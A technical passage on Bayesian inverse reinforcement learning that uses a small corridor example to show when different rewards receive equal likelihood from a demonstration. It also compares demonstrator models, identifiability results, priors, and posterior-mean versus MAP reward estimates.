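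The half-space condition can also exclude a reward that belongs to C(D). Suppose the agent has reward D and the observed action is "right" in state 2. The agent's policy is to go right everywhere, so the condition is 0.81k ≥ o. The reward (−1,−4) is negative at both ends. Under it, the best plan is to go right and then walk back and forth between the ends forever, for a return of 0. "Right" is therefore optimal, so the reward belongs to C(D). But the half-space condition is calculated as if the agent carried on to the black end, for a return of −3.24, so it excludes this reward.

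Cakmak and Lopes make the same substitution. They start from the condition on Q* and rewrite it with feature counts under a single policy. They use C(D) for the resulting intersection of half-spaces, so the symbol means something different in their paper.

The substitution does no harm for Brown and Niekum's main purpose, which is to find demonstrations whose half-spaces together equal BEC(π). With such demonstrations, π is optimal under every remaining reward, so it is correct to assume that the agent continues with π. The two sets also happen to coincide for the bottom-row demonstration in the six-state grid. But they can differ when the demonstration is short, and then C(D) is the set that corresponds to BIRL, because the softmax uses the Q* of each candidate reward.

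### One piece for each policy

A reward is in C(D) if and only if at least one of its optimal policies takes all the demonstrated actions. Amin and Singh call such a reward consistent with the trajectory. C(D) is therefore the union of the sets BEC(π) for all policies π that agree with the demonstration. When the learner observes a full policy, this union reduces to the single set BEC(π) for that policy.

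Four policies in the corridor agree with "left" in state 2:

| Action in state 2 | Action in state 3 | Action in state 4 | Rewards that make the policy optimal | Candidates in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | left | o ≥ 0 and k ≤ 0.81o | B |
| left | left | right | o ≥ 0 and 0.81o ≤ k ≤ o | A |
| left | right | right | o ≥ 0 and o ≤ k ≤ o/0.81 | A, C |
| left | right | left | o = 0 and k ≤ 0 | none |

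A appears twice because it makes both actions optimal in state 3. Under the policy in the last row, an agent in state 3 or 4 walks back and forth forever, which is optimal only if neither end is worth anything.

These pieces form a single wedge, but a union of cones can have gaps. For the observation "right" in state 2, C(D) would be the set where o ≤ 0 or o ≤ 0.81k. This set contains (2,4) and (−1,−4), but their average is (0.5,0), and an agent with that reward should go left. So the average of two rewards that explain a demonstration may not explain it.

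Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove a theorem in *Offline Inverse RL* that helps explain the difference. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps and assume that the learner knows what the expert does in every state the expert reaches. They show that a reward fits this behaviour if and only if no deviation gives a higher expected return, whatever policy the agent would follow in the states the expert never reaches. For each such policy, this condition gives a set of half-spaces. C(D) is the intersection of all of these half-spaces, so it is always convex.

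The same reasoning works for "left" in state 2, because that action ends the episode. If the agent would turn back after a step to the right, the condition is o ≥ 0.81o. If it would continue to the black end, the condition is o ≥ 0.81k, and if it would pace between states 3 and 4, the condition is o ≥ 0. Together these give C(D). With B's policy held fixed, BEC(D|π) imposes only the condition for turning back, which is why it contains candidate D. "Right" in state 2 doesn't end the episode, so the value of the observed action also depends on what the agent does next. The theorem does not cover that case, and the set has a gap.

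All of this assumes, as BIRL does, that the environment's dynamics are known. Lazzati and colleagues show that a learner cannot recover the exact set of consistent rewards when it has to estimate the dynamics from recorded data that cover only part of the environment. It can only bound that set between a smaller one, whose rewards are consistent under every model of the dynamics that the data allow, and a larger one, whose rewards are consistent under at least one such model.

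### Why the likelihoods are equal

Brown and Niekum illustrate their claim with a small Markov chain. Their explanation is that the BIRL likelihood only measures how well the demonstration matches the optimal policy for a given reward. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The likelihood depends on the reward only through the action gaps in the demonstrated states.
2. As α goes to infinity, the factor for a demonstrated action goes to 1 if that action is strictly better than every alternative, and to 0 if some alternative is better.
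3. The likelihood of the demonstration is the product of these factors.
4. Therefore every reward under which all the demonstrated actions are strictly best has a likelihood of 1 in the limit, whatever it prescribes in other states.

The likelihood depends on action gaps because of the form of the softmax and because Ramachandran and Amir assume one factor for each observed state-action pair. The exponential has little to do with it, since any likelihood that scored an action by the Q-values in the state where it was taken would also not depend on which actions are optimal in other states, except through their effect on those Q-values.

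More data from the same states would not distinguish these rewards. *Generalizing Behavior* considers a learner that knows the exact probability of every action in a set of states, as if it had watched a softmax expert there forever. A reward fits if its Q* reproduces these probabilities, which places no direct requirement on other states. Bajgar and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that Q* depends only on the expected reward. If a state's reward is random, demonstrations therefore carry information about its average but not about how much it varies.

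The limit follows from the second form of the softmax, which is 1 divided by a sum with one term, exp(−α × action gap), for each available action. The demonstrated action contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum. As α grows, the term for an alternative with a lower Q* shrinks towards 0 because its action gap is positive, while the term for an alternative with a higher Q* grows without limit because its gap is negative. The sum therefore goes to 1 if every alternative is worse, and to infinity if any alternative is better. An alternative that ties with the demonstrated action adds another 1 to the sum, so rewards on the edge of C(D), such as the all-zero reward, have a limiting likelihood below 1.

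Brown and Niekum prove part of this in a lemma, which states that in the limit the likelihood of a reward is 0 exactly when some other action has a higher value than a demonstrated one. This identifies the rewards that BIRL rules out, but showing that the remaining rewards all have the same likelihood also requires the value of the limit.

The lemma also extends to two other methods. Maximum likelihood IRL uses the same likelihood as BIRL but looks for the single reward with the highest likelihood. In the error-free limit, more than one reward ties for the highest likelihood, so the answer depends on how the algorithm searches. The other method, policy matching, fits the learner's policy to the observed one. Melo, Lopes and Ferreira had earlier proved that it has the same set of solutions as BIRL.

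### How many policies the demonstration leaves open

The demonstrated actions do not restrict what an optimal policy can do in other states. For any policy that agrees with the demonstration, we can define a reward that is 0 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 when it takes another. Lazzati and colleagues mention this reward to show that the observed expert is always optimal under at least one reward. In every state, that policy's action has a Q* of 0 and every other action has a Q* of −1, so the policy is strictly optimal everywhere and the reward's likelihood is 1 in the limit.

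The same construction works for every policy that agrees with the demonstration. With m actions and n undemonstrated states, there are mⁿ such policies. For four actions and ten undemonstrated states, that is just over a million. Each policy is the unique optimal policy for some reward with a likelihood of 1. These rewards have the same action gaps, so they would have equal likelihoods at any value of α.

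This requires rewards that can depend on the action. When the rewards have only a few features, fewer optimal policies are possible. In the corridor, with only o and k to choose, a reward that makes "left" strictly best in state 2 must have a positive o. That excludes pacing between states 3 and 4, leaving three of the four policies in the table. A designer who knows which features matter can therefore remove some of the ambiguity before seeing any data by restricting the reward to those features, but the likelihood still doesn't distinguish between the remaining policies.

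### The argument applied to A, B and C

In the corridor, the reward at the black end can affect the likelihood only by changing the value of "right" in state 2, the one demonstrated state. As k rises from 0 to 1 with o fixed at 1, the best action in state 4 changes from left to right, but the gap in state 2 stays at 0.19 because the best plan after a step to the right is still worth 0.81. Once k exceeds 1, the black end becomes the better destination after that step, and the gap is 1 − 0.81k. It reaches zero when k is about 1.235, at the edge of C(D).

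So the likelihood can carry information about a place the agent never visited, in this case that the black end is not valuable enough to make an agent in state 2 walk there. But this still allows a wide range of values for k, and the best actions in states 3 and 4 change within that range.

Under A, B and C, "left" is strictly better than "right" in state 2, so their likelihoods should all approach 1. At α = 100, the likelihoods of A and B are within 10⁻⁸ of 1, and that of C is within 2 × 10⁻⁵. The likelihood of D is about 10⁻²⁷. A also has a tie in state 3, but the likelihood has no factor for that state, so the tie doesn't affect it.

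B and C therefore have the same likelihood in the limit, but the softmax could distinguish them with a single observation from state 4, where their optimal actions differ. If the agent went left there, the action gap would be 0.81 under B and −0.209 under C, so the likelihood of C would go to 0.

### What counts as the same policy class

Rewards in the same policy class have the same likelihood, where the class contains all the policies that agree with the demonstration. If the class meant only the rewards that share one optimal policy, this statement would describe a much smaller and mostly harmless ambiguity.

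Brown and Niekum show why the smaller ambiguity is mostly harmless. They state that the learner's policy loss is zero if it picks any non-constant reward from BEC of the true optimal policy. This holds away from the edge of the set, but rewards on the edge can have additional optimal actions. For example, if the true reward is (1,0.9), A is in the set, but an agent optimizing A could go right from state 3, for a return of 0.81 instead of 0.9 under the true reward.

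*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the term "behaviourally equivalent" in a stricter sense. It considers a person whose own preferences are added to the reward of each new task, and calls two sets of preferences equivalent only if they lead to the same optimal policies in every task and every environment. By this standard, even (1,0) and (2,0) are not equivalent. If a task adds 1.5 at the black end, the totals are (1,1.5) and (2,1.5), and an agent in state 2 should go right under the first but left under the second. The paper argues that any remaining difference between two rewards that meet this standard is only a matter of representation.

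The class in the equal-likelihood result is much looser than either of these. Lazzati and colleagues call two policies equivalent on a set of states if they choose the same actions in those states. For "left" in state 2, the class consists of the four policies in the table. Rewards B and C have different optimal policies, but both policies belong to this class, so the two rewards have the same likelihood in the limit.

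Lazzati and colleagues also argue that if the goal is to do well from the expert's own starting states, there is no need to require optimal behaviour in states the expert never reaches. Every policy in the class earns the same return from those starting states, because it never leaves the expert's path. The argument does not apply to a corridor learner that may start in state 3 or 4.

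## When the likelihoods are exactly equal and when they differ

Brown and Niekum's claim that rewards with different optimal policies score the same is true of B and C only in the error-free limit, and for some other consistent rewards it fails even there. To separate the cases, write the factor for one demonstrated action as

P(a|s,R) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−α × gap))

where the sum runs over the alternatives to a. Two rewards with the same gaps in every demonstrated state have the same likelihood at every α, however much they differ elsewhere. In the corridor, "left" in state 2 has only one alternative, so the sum has a single term:

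| Reward (o, k) | Gap | α = 1 | α = 10 | α = 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 0.19 | 0.547 | 0.870 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| B (1, 0) | 0.19 | 0.547 | 0.870 | 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| C (1, 1.1) | 0.109 | 0.527 | 0.748 | 0.99998 | 1 |
| D (1, 2) | −0.62 | 0.350 | 0.002 | 10⁻²⁷ | 0 |
| A doubled (2, 2) | 0.38 | 0.594 | 0.978 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 |
| Edge of C(D) (0.81, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
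| All-zero (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Ties

Each tied alternative adds 1 to the denominator, so m actions that tie for best each have probability 1/m in the limit. The limiting likelihood of a reward in C(D) is the product of these fractions over the demonstrated states. It equals 1 only if none of those states has a tie, so the equal-likelihood claim needs this extra condition.

The effect usefully lowers the likelihood of the all-zero reward, which belongs to C(D) for every possible demonstration. In the corridor its likelihood is 1/2, about half that of A, B or C at α = 100. With four actions and ten demonstrated steps it would be 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. Ng and Russell needed a separate rule to exclude this reward, but the softmax makes it improbable without one.

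The reward (0.001, 0) makes "left" strictly best, so its likelihood approaches 1 as α grows, but at α = 100 it is still only 0.505. However large α is, some rewards in C(D) are so close to zero that their likelihood is near 1/2, so the likelihood is never completely flat across the set.

Ties would also separate A from B if the demonstration included state 3. If the agent goes left there, the likelihood of this step in the limit is 1/2 under A, 1 under B and 0 under C. Under A the agent is indifferent and would go right half the time, so the observation favours B over A by two to one, and five such observations favour B by 32 to one. The second ratio is correct if an indifferent agent makes a fresh random choice each time. If it has a habit of going left when it is indifferent, the other four observations add nothing to the first, and the softmax overstates the evidence for B.

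### A finite α

A and B have different optimal policies but the same gap in state 2, so their likelihoods are equal at every α. The likelihoods of B and C are only approximately equal. B's likelihood is 1.04 times C's at α = 1, 1.16 times at α = 10 and 1.00002 times at α = 100, with a peak of about 1.16 near α = 9. The ratio is close to 1 at low α because the agent's choices are close to random under both rewards, and at very high α because even C's smaller gap makes "left" almost certain.

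This small difference compounds if the agent passes through state 2 many times and always goes left. At α = 10, the ratio exceeds 100 to one after 31 observations. Under C, the agent should go right by mistake about a quarter of the time, so a long run without mistakes is evidence for the wider gap. But that inference depends on α being right. An agent with reward C that never errs would produce the same 31 observations, and the learner would wrongly become almost certain of B. No number of visits to state 2 would distinguish A from B.

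We can also work out how large α must be before the limit is a good approximation. Suppose the demonstration has n steps, each state has m actions, and every gap is at least g. The likelihood is then at least

1 − n(m − 1) exp(−αg)

For ten steps and four actions, αg = 8 is enough to bring the likelihood within about 1% of 1. The single step in the corridor needs only αg = 4.6, which for C means an α of about 42. A learner that uses α = 10 with rewards of this size is well short of the limit, so its likelihood still contains some information about how much reward a mistake would lose.

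### The scale of the rewards

Doubling A's rewards leaves every optimal policy unchanged, but at α = 1 it raises the likelihood from 0.547 to 0.594. A and B have different optimal policies but equal likelihoods. So at a finite α, sharing an optimal policy is neither necessary nor sufficient for two rewards to have the same likelihood.

Since doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling α, the data can determine only their product. If the rewards have no limit and every demonstrated action is strictly best, no scale fits best either, because scaling the rewards up always raises the likelihood, which approaches 1 without reaching it.

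A learner has to fix the scale by some convention, and the convention can affect which rewards have equal likelihoods. The four corridor candidates all have o = 1. If we instead require the absolute values of the two numbers to sum to 1, as Brown and Niekum do for feature weights, A becomes (0.5, 0.5) and B remains (1, 0). A's gap falls to 0.095, and at α = 10 its likelihood is 0.721, compared with 0.870 for B. A's likelihood is lower because the fixed total is split between two ends, which leaves less for the end that the agent chose.

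This convention doesn't remove the ambiguity. Under it, (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) both have a gap of 0.095 and are equally likely at every α, yet from state 4 the agent should enter the black end under the first reward and avoid it under the second. The convention also doesn't affect the limiting likelihoods, because multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which action is best.

### Potential shaping

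Some changes to a reward leave the softmax exactly the same in every state. Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move, is the main example. Since the additions and later subtractions cancel, only the first subtraction remains over a whole trajectory:

new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state. This holds for every trajectory from s₀, whichever action comes first, so the best continuation does not change and

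new Q*(s,a) = old Q*(s,a) − Φ(s)

The shift depends on the state but not on the action, so it leaves the gaps and the softmax unchanged.

For example, if Φ is 0.5 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, the Q* of "left" in state 2 under reward A falls from 1 to 0.5, and that of "right" falls from 0.81 to 0.31. The gap is still 0.19, so the likelihood is unchanged at every α.

Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be 0 in terminal states, and the corridor shows why. If Φ were 1 at the black end, the agent would gain 0.9 for entering it, and no later step would offset that gain. A would become (1, 1.9), and an agent in state 2 should then go right.

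They also prove a converse, that adding some amount to each action's value leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged only if the amount is the same for every action. Doubling the reward therefore changes the probabilities unless all the actions tie, whereas shaping leaves them unchanged because it adds the same amount to the value of every action in a given state.

### What a whole policy determines

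So far the learner has seen only one state. Skalse and colleagues ask what it could learn from the demonstrator's entire policy if it knew the environment and had unlimited data. Their theorems have the form "the policy determines R up to" a set of transformations, meaning that two rewards produce the same policy exactly when one of those transformations turns the first into the second.

If an optimal demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability, its policy determines the reward R up to optimality-preserving transformations. These are all the changes to R that keep the same optimal actions in every state.

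For a given α, the policy of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator narrows down R much further, determining it up to potential shaping and what the paper calls S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes how an action's reward depends on the next state but keeps the action's expected reward the same. For example, if an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 can become 2 and 0. Moves in the corridor are deterministic, so S′-redistribution can only change the rewards of transitions that never happen.

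The proof works because we can turn the softmax around. If a learner knows the probabilities of two actions, it can recover the gap between them:

Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b) = (1/α) log [ P(a|s) / P(b|s) ]

Once the gaps between Q-values are known in every state, only a common level for each state's Q-values is missing, and choosing those levels amounts to potential shaping. In the corridor at α = 1, an agent in state 4 goes left with probability 0.453 under A and 0.692 under B, so the complete policies of A and B differ. Shaping also cannot turn one pair (o,k) into another, because it would put rewards on the moves between states 2, 3 and 4. With α known, the full softmax policy would determine o and k exactly.

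A demonstrator who makes mistakes is more informative than a perfect one. Under the softmax, mistakes that lose more value are rarer, so their frequencies measure the gaps between action values, whereas a perfect demonstrator's choices show only which gaps are positive.

Skalse and colleagues extend both results from policies to sampled trajectories. A softmax demonstrator takes every action with positive probability, so it eventually visits every reachable state. Its trajectories therefore determine the reward up to the two transformations above and any change to the rewards of unreachable transitions. An optimal demonstrator's trajectories determine the best actions only in the states it visits, so trajectories that start in state 2 don't distinguish B from C.

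"Eventually" can mean after a very long time. Under B, an agent in state 2 goes right about 13% of the time at α = 10, but only about six times in a billion at α = 100. The theorem holds at both values, but at α = 100 no realistic dataset would include states 3 and 4 unless the agent sometimes started there. The paper leaves finite data and demonstrators who don't follow the assumed model to future work. Both limitations matter here because the additional information comes from the exact frequencies of mistakes.

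### One error rate for every mistake

A likelihood can depend only on which actions are optimal, and not on the size of the gaps. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) give all the optimal actions in a state the same probability, while all the other actions share another, usually lower, probability. Suppose an agent with a single best action takes it 90% of the time. "Left" in state 2 then has a likelihood of 0.9 under A, B and C, and 0.1 under D. C now has the same likelihood as A and B even though the agent errs 10% of the time, whereas with the softmax they were equal only in the limit of no errors.

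Doubling a reward doesn't change the likelihood, which depends only on which actions are best. Melo and Lopes assume that no two candidate rewards have the same optimal actions in every state. They discard one of any pair that does and add its prior probability to the other. This removes the harmless ambiguity, but B and C remain separate candidates with the same likelihood.

This model discards the information in the frequencies of mistakes. If the error rate is the same for every reward, the policy and the sets of best actions determine each other, so even unlimited data leave as much ambiguity about the reward as an optimal demonstrator would. But the learner doesn't have to assume that worse mistakes are rarer by exactly the amount the softmax requires.

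Ties still lower the likelihood in this version because tied actions share the probability. For tasks with several optimal actions, Melo and Lopes propose a variant in which the likelihood depends only on whether the observed action is optimal under the reward. If it is, the reward gets the full 0.9. "Left" in state 3 then counts equally for A and B, which avoids the problem with habits. But the all-zero reward also gets 0.9 for every action, because every action is optimal under it, so no demonstration can be evidence against it. The scores of the individual actions also no longer sum to 1. Melo and Lopes call the update more conservative because it eliminates candidates more slowly. It is safe only if the designer has already excluded trivial rewards.

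Their main purpose is to let the learner choose the state in which it sees the next action. The simplest version of their algorithm queries the expert about the state where the weighted votes of the remaining candidates agree least. With B and C equally probable, the candidates agree on state 2 and split evenly on states 3 and 4, so the learner queries state 3 or 4. The answer then favours one candidate by nine to one.

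Such questions help most when the candidates share some structure. Melo and Lopes note that if the set of rewards is rich enough that every policy is optimal for some reward in it, the learner cannot generalise across states and must sample every state sufficiently. This fits the previous section's construction of a separate reward for each policy.

### Scoring whole trajectories

Maximum-entropy IRL gives a probability to the whole trajectory instead of to each action. Melo and Lopes describe the original method, by Ziebart and colleagues, as choosing the task representation that makes the observed behaviour most likely under the maximum-entropy distribution. In its simplest form, the probability of a trajectory is

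P(trajectory|R) = exp(α × return) / Σ exp(α × return)

where the sum runs over all the trajectories the agent could have taken.

Suppose that an agent in state 2 of the corridor can only walk straight to one end or the other. Going left returns o and going right returns 0.81k. At α = 1 (a temperature of 1), the likelihood of the left path is 0.547 under A and 0.731 under B, although the two rewards had exactly equal likelihoods under the softmax over Q*. They differ here because an agent with reward B that steps right must continue to the black end and get nothing, whereas under the softmax over Q* it would turn back and still collect 0.81.

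So the learner gains some information about the black end, but partly because of which paths we included. If we add the path that goes right and then turns back, the likelihoods fall to 0.377 under A and 0.456 under B. If we allowed paths of any length, the sum would be infinite, because there are infinitely many walks between the ends and each has a return of at least 0, which adds at least 1 to the sum. A method that scores trajectories this way has to limit their length or restrict which paths it includes.

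A later version, maximum causal entropy, returns to probabilities for single actions. It replaces Q* with a "soft" Q, which Skalse and colleagues define by

Q_soft(s,a) = expected value of [ reward + γ × (1/α) log Σ exp(α Q_soft(s′,b)) ]

The sum runs over the actions b in the next state. This formula replaces the maximum in Q* with a smooth version that also counts actions other than the best one. An agent with several good options therefore gets a higher value than an agent with only one, even if their best options are equally good. After a step to the right, an agent with reward A can do well at either end, so going right is more attractive than under B.

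The following likelihoods for "left" in state 2 use α = 10, except in the second row, which uses an error rate of 10%. The causal-entropy values include nothing from after the episode ends.

| Model of the demonstrator | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over Q* | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.002 |
| One error rate (Melo and Lopes) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Maximum entropy, two direct paths | 0.870 | 0.99995 | 0.748 | 0.002 |
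| Maximum causal entropy | 0.737 | 0.829 | 0.637 | 0.002 |

As α grows, the maximum-entropy and causal-entropy likelihoods of A, B and C all approach 1. The maximum-entropy likelihoods do so because, of the two direct paths, the left one has the higher return under all three rewards. The causal-entropy likelihoods do so because the soft Q approaches Q*. The standard likelihood is therefore exactly equal for A and B at every α, while all of these models give A and B equal likelihoods in the error-free limit.

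In the causal version, a low α can make the best action unlikely. At α = 1, "left" is the best action but has a probability below 8% under both A and B, because the value of keeping options open is so large relative to rewards of 1 that the agent prefers wandering to finishing. These differences matter less when the learner can see the full policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that a maximum-causal-entropy policy determines the reward up to the same transformations as a Boltzmann-rational one.

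### Are updates based on Q-values rational?

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to using Q-values in the likelihood at all. They argue that the BIRL formula is a loss-based function and not a true likelihood, so the result is a Gibbs posterior, a distribution that reweights the prior by the exponential of a loss. They then say that such updates are "not rational" unless they meet five conditions, which they take from work by Bissiri and colleagues:

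1. Updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating once on the sum of their losses.
2. Restricting the candidates to a subset before the update gives the same result as doing so afterwards.
3. If one observation has a higher loss than another for some candidates and the same loss for the rest, it leaves those candidates with less probability.
4. A loss that is the same for every candidate leaves the prior unchanged.
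5. Adding a constant to the loss changes nothing.

Mandyam and colleagues argue that there is no way to confirm the third condition for Q*. But the conditions apply to the rule that combines a loss with a prior, and Q* is only an ingredient of the loss. The rule in a Gibbs posterior is

new probability ∝ exp(−loss) × old probability

and it satisfies all five for any finite loss. Exponentials of sums multiply, which gives the first condition. Multiplying and renormalising gives the same result whether we drop candidates before or after. A higher loss makes exp(−loss) smaller, which gives the third condition as long as the affected candidates have some but not all of the prior probability. Constants cancel in the normalisation, which gives the last two.

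However, a learner can pass all five tests with a bad model of the demonstrator, because the tests concern only whether its updates are coherent with one another. The version of BIRL without the normalising constant passes them, even though it favours large rewards that contradict the demonstration. With the constant included, the softmax is an ordinary conditional probability, so Bayes' rule applies in the usual way.

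They also make two stronger points. The first is that a high Q-value doesn't mean the agent is likely to visit the state. Under A, "right" in state 4 has a Q* of 1, the same as "left" in state 2, but an optimal agent that starts in state 2 never visits state 4. Using exp(αQ*) as a joint probability of state and action would therefore be a mistake, which the standard softmax avoids by conditioning on the state. The second is that estimates of Q* can be wrong in rarely visited states. This is a practical problem in large environments, where a learner cannot compute Q* exactly and errors in the estimates directly affect the likelihood.

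### Estimating the likelihood from other agents

The alternative that Mandyam and colleagues propose, KD-BIRL, estimates the likelihood from examples. It needs a training set of state-action pairs from agents whose rewards are known. To score a candidate R, the method asks how often agents with rewards similar to R did something similar to the observed action:

P(s,a|R) ≈ Σ_j K(distance from (s,a) to (s_j,a_j)) × K′(distance from R to R_j) / Σ_j K′(distance from R to R_j)

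K and K′ are kernels, which give a high weight to close matches and a low weight to distant ones. Two bandwidths control how quickly the weights fall with distance. The sampler no longer has to compute Q* for each proposed reward, because all the planning happens when the training agents learn their policies.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true likelihood as the training set grows, provided the training rewards cover the space well enough. If the number of demonstrations also grows, the posterior concentrates on an equivalence class around the true reward. They define that class as all rewards with the same likelihood function, so the theorem does not separate rewards that would produce the same data.

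They tested the method in a two-by-two grid where only the last state had a reward, after training it on agents rewarded in the first or second state. They report that its posterior was more concentrated around the true reward than that of standard BIRL, though BIRL's was also close. BIRL did not have the training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood. The likelihood as they describe it also cannot explain why the posterior concentrated around the true reward, because with a Gaussian kernel, Euclidean distance and only those two training rewards, the rewards of the last two states cancel out of the formula.

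KD-BIRL did less well in a five-by-five grid, where it had to infer 25 separate rewards. Its average reward still led to the correct corner but was wrong in some other states. In a simulated sepsis treatment task, Mandyam and colleagues compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 expert observations, KD-BIRL had consistently lower policy loss than AVRIL, a faster approximate form of Bayesian IRL that uses Q-values. Data from related tasks can help when demonstrations are scarce, but that advantage doesn't show that the softmax is flawed.

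Unlike the softmax, KD-BIRL estimates the probability of the state and the action together, which affects its likelihoods for B and C. Suppose the training agents never err and start equally often in states 2, 3 and 4, and the kernels count only exact matches. Under B, the three starts produce six state-action pairs, and three of these are "left" in state 2, because every agent passes through that state on its way to the orange end. Under C, they produce four pairs, and only one is "left" in state 2. The likelihood of that pair is therefore 0.5 under B and 0.25 under C. It is 0.375 under A, if the agent breaks the tie in state 3 at random, and 0 under D.

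So the likelihood can differ between B and C even when agents make no mistakes, but only because of how often they visit state 2. If we divide by that frequency, A, B and C all have likelihood 1 again. As with strong sampling, the two-to-one preference for B is justified only if the learner drew its observation at random from everything such an agent does.

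## What the posterior says when the likelihood does not discriminate

A learner that gives B and C the same likelihood still assigns each a probability, and it still has to choose an action if it reaches state 4. The demonstration doesn't distinguish B from C, so the choice between them depends on the prior.

### The prior, cut down to C(D)

In the error-free limit, the likelihood is 1 inside C(D) and 0 outside it. It is lower on the edge, where actions tie, but in the corridor the edge has zero probability under any smooth prior. Bayes' rule then gives

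P(R|D) = P(R) / P(C(D)) if R is in C(D), and 0 otherwise

where P(C(D)) is the prior probability of the whole consistent set. Any two consistent rewards keep the ratio they had before the demonstration. The probability of a policy is therefore its share of the prior volume of C(D).

Suppose the designer of the corridor learner knows only that each end is worth between 0 and 1, and makes the prior uniform over that square. The shares are then areas:

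| Policy | Rewards | Before | After, error-free limit | After, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left everywhere | k < 0.81o | 40.5% | 68% | 62% |
| right only in state 4 | 0.81o < k < o | 9.5% | 16% | 14% |
| right in states 3 and 4 | o < k < o/0.81 | 9.5% | 16% | 12% |
| right everywhere | k > o/0.81 | 40.5% | 0% | 12% |

The first three areas, those of the policies consistent with the demonstration, add up to 0.595. In the error-free limit, going left everywhere therefore has a posterior probability of 0.405/0.595, or 68%. It is 4.3 times as probable as either of the other two consistent policies, as it was before the demonstration. B belongs to the first row. C lies just outside the square, but scaling it down to (0.91, 1) puts it in the third row.

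Other uninformative priors lead to different posteriors. If both rewards can range from −1 to 1, the probability that going left everywhere is optimal rises to 88%, because that policy is also best whenever the orange end has a positive reward and the black end a negative one. If the prior treats the three consistent policies as equally probable, each has a posterior probability of one third. The probability that an optimal agent would go left from state 4 is therefore 68%, 88% or 33% after the same observation, depending on the prior.

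Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) ran into this limit in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. Their method uses a softmax likelihood to sort demonstrations from several experts into groups with different rewards. On a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects, it sorted 20 trajectories from two types of expert perfectly. With three types, its score fell to 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and adjusting the prior didn't help. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so the experts who liked blue could only avoid red, and they often moved like the experts who liked black. The method did no better on a second grid with all the colours, because the trajectories still overlapped. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the score was limited by how distinct the experts' behaviour was, not by the prior or the sampler.

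### Acting on the average reward

To choose a policy from a posterior, Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging the rewards and acting optimally for the average. Their Theorem 3 says that this minimises the expected policy loss. The proof uses the fact that the return of a fixed policy is linear in the reward:

V^π(s,R) = w(s,π) · R, so E[V^π(s,R)] = w(s,π) · E[R]

Here w(s,π) lists the discounted number of visits to each state. A policy's expected return therefore depends on the posterior only through the mean reward, and the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected return from every state. Policy loss compares a policy's return with the best possible return, which doesn't depend on what the learner does.

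The theorem is slightly stronger than this argument supports. It allows any p-norm for combining the losses in different states, including the norm that counts only the worst state, but expectation and maximum cannot be interchanged. A counterexample has two unrelated decisions and two equally probable rewards. In one decision, option a loses 1 under the first reward, and option b loses 1.1 under the second. In the other, option c loses 1 under the second reward, and option d loses 1.1 under the first. Options a and c are optimal for the mean reward, but one of them loses 1 whichever reward is true, so their expected worst-state loss is 1. Choosing b and c loses nothing under the first reward and at most 1.1 in any one state under the second, so the expected worst-state loss is 0.55. The theorem holds for the sum over states, which is the measure Ramachandran and Amir used in their experiments,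 and for the loss from any single starting state.

With the uniform prior on the square, the mean reward in the corridor is about (0.657, 0.387). From state 4, going left is worth 0.81 × 0.657 = 0.532 and going right is worth 0.387. The learner therefore goes left, although nobody has demonstrated anything there. If C is the true reward, the learner gets 1.1 − 0.81 = 0.29 less than it would by going right.

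The decision is sound given the prior, since the expected loss from state 4 is 0.039 for going left and 0.184 for going right. It also depends on the demonstration. Before observing it, the learner had a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and would have gone right. Ruling out rewards like D raised the average value of the orange end and lowered that of the black end. But the demonstration was not evidence against C, which lost no probability relative to B.

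### The most probable reward

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue against using the posterior mean as the reward estimate. The mean includes every reward with some posterior probability, and infinitely many of these are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, so the mean can be inconsistent with it too.

Choi and Kim give an example with a chain of five states. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other always returns it to the leftmost state. The reward is 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 elsewhere, and an optimal agent always tries to move right. The learner sees the optimal action in every state and must infer only the two end rewards. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the posterior mean reward makes "return" the better action in the leftmost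 state. With a uniform prior, it makes "return" better in two states. Choi and Kim prefer the reward with the highest posterior probability, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which gives the correct policy under both priors.

The failure in the chain occurs only when α is finite. The likelihood then gives mistakes nonzero probability, so the posterior includes some rewards under which the expert's actions were wrong. In the error-free limit, observing the expert's full policy would leave only the rewards in that policy's behavioural equivalence class. Because this class is convex, the average of those rewards could not fall outside it.

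With a short demonstration, C(D) need not be convex, so the observed action can be suboptimal under the average even in that limit. For example, (2,4) and (−1,−4) are both consistent with "right" in state 2, but the optimal action under their average is "left". If these are the only candidates and equally probable, going left is still the sensible choice for a learner that, unlike the demonstrator, doesn't know which reward is correct. The best action after the step to the right differs between the two rewards, and no plan that starts with that step has an expected return above 0.405, while going left gives 0.5.

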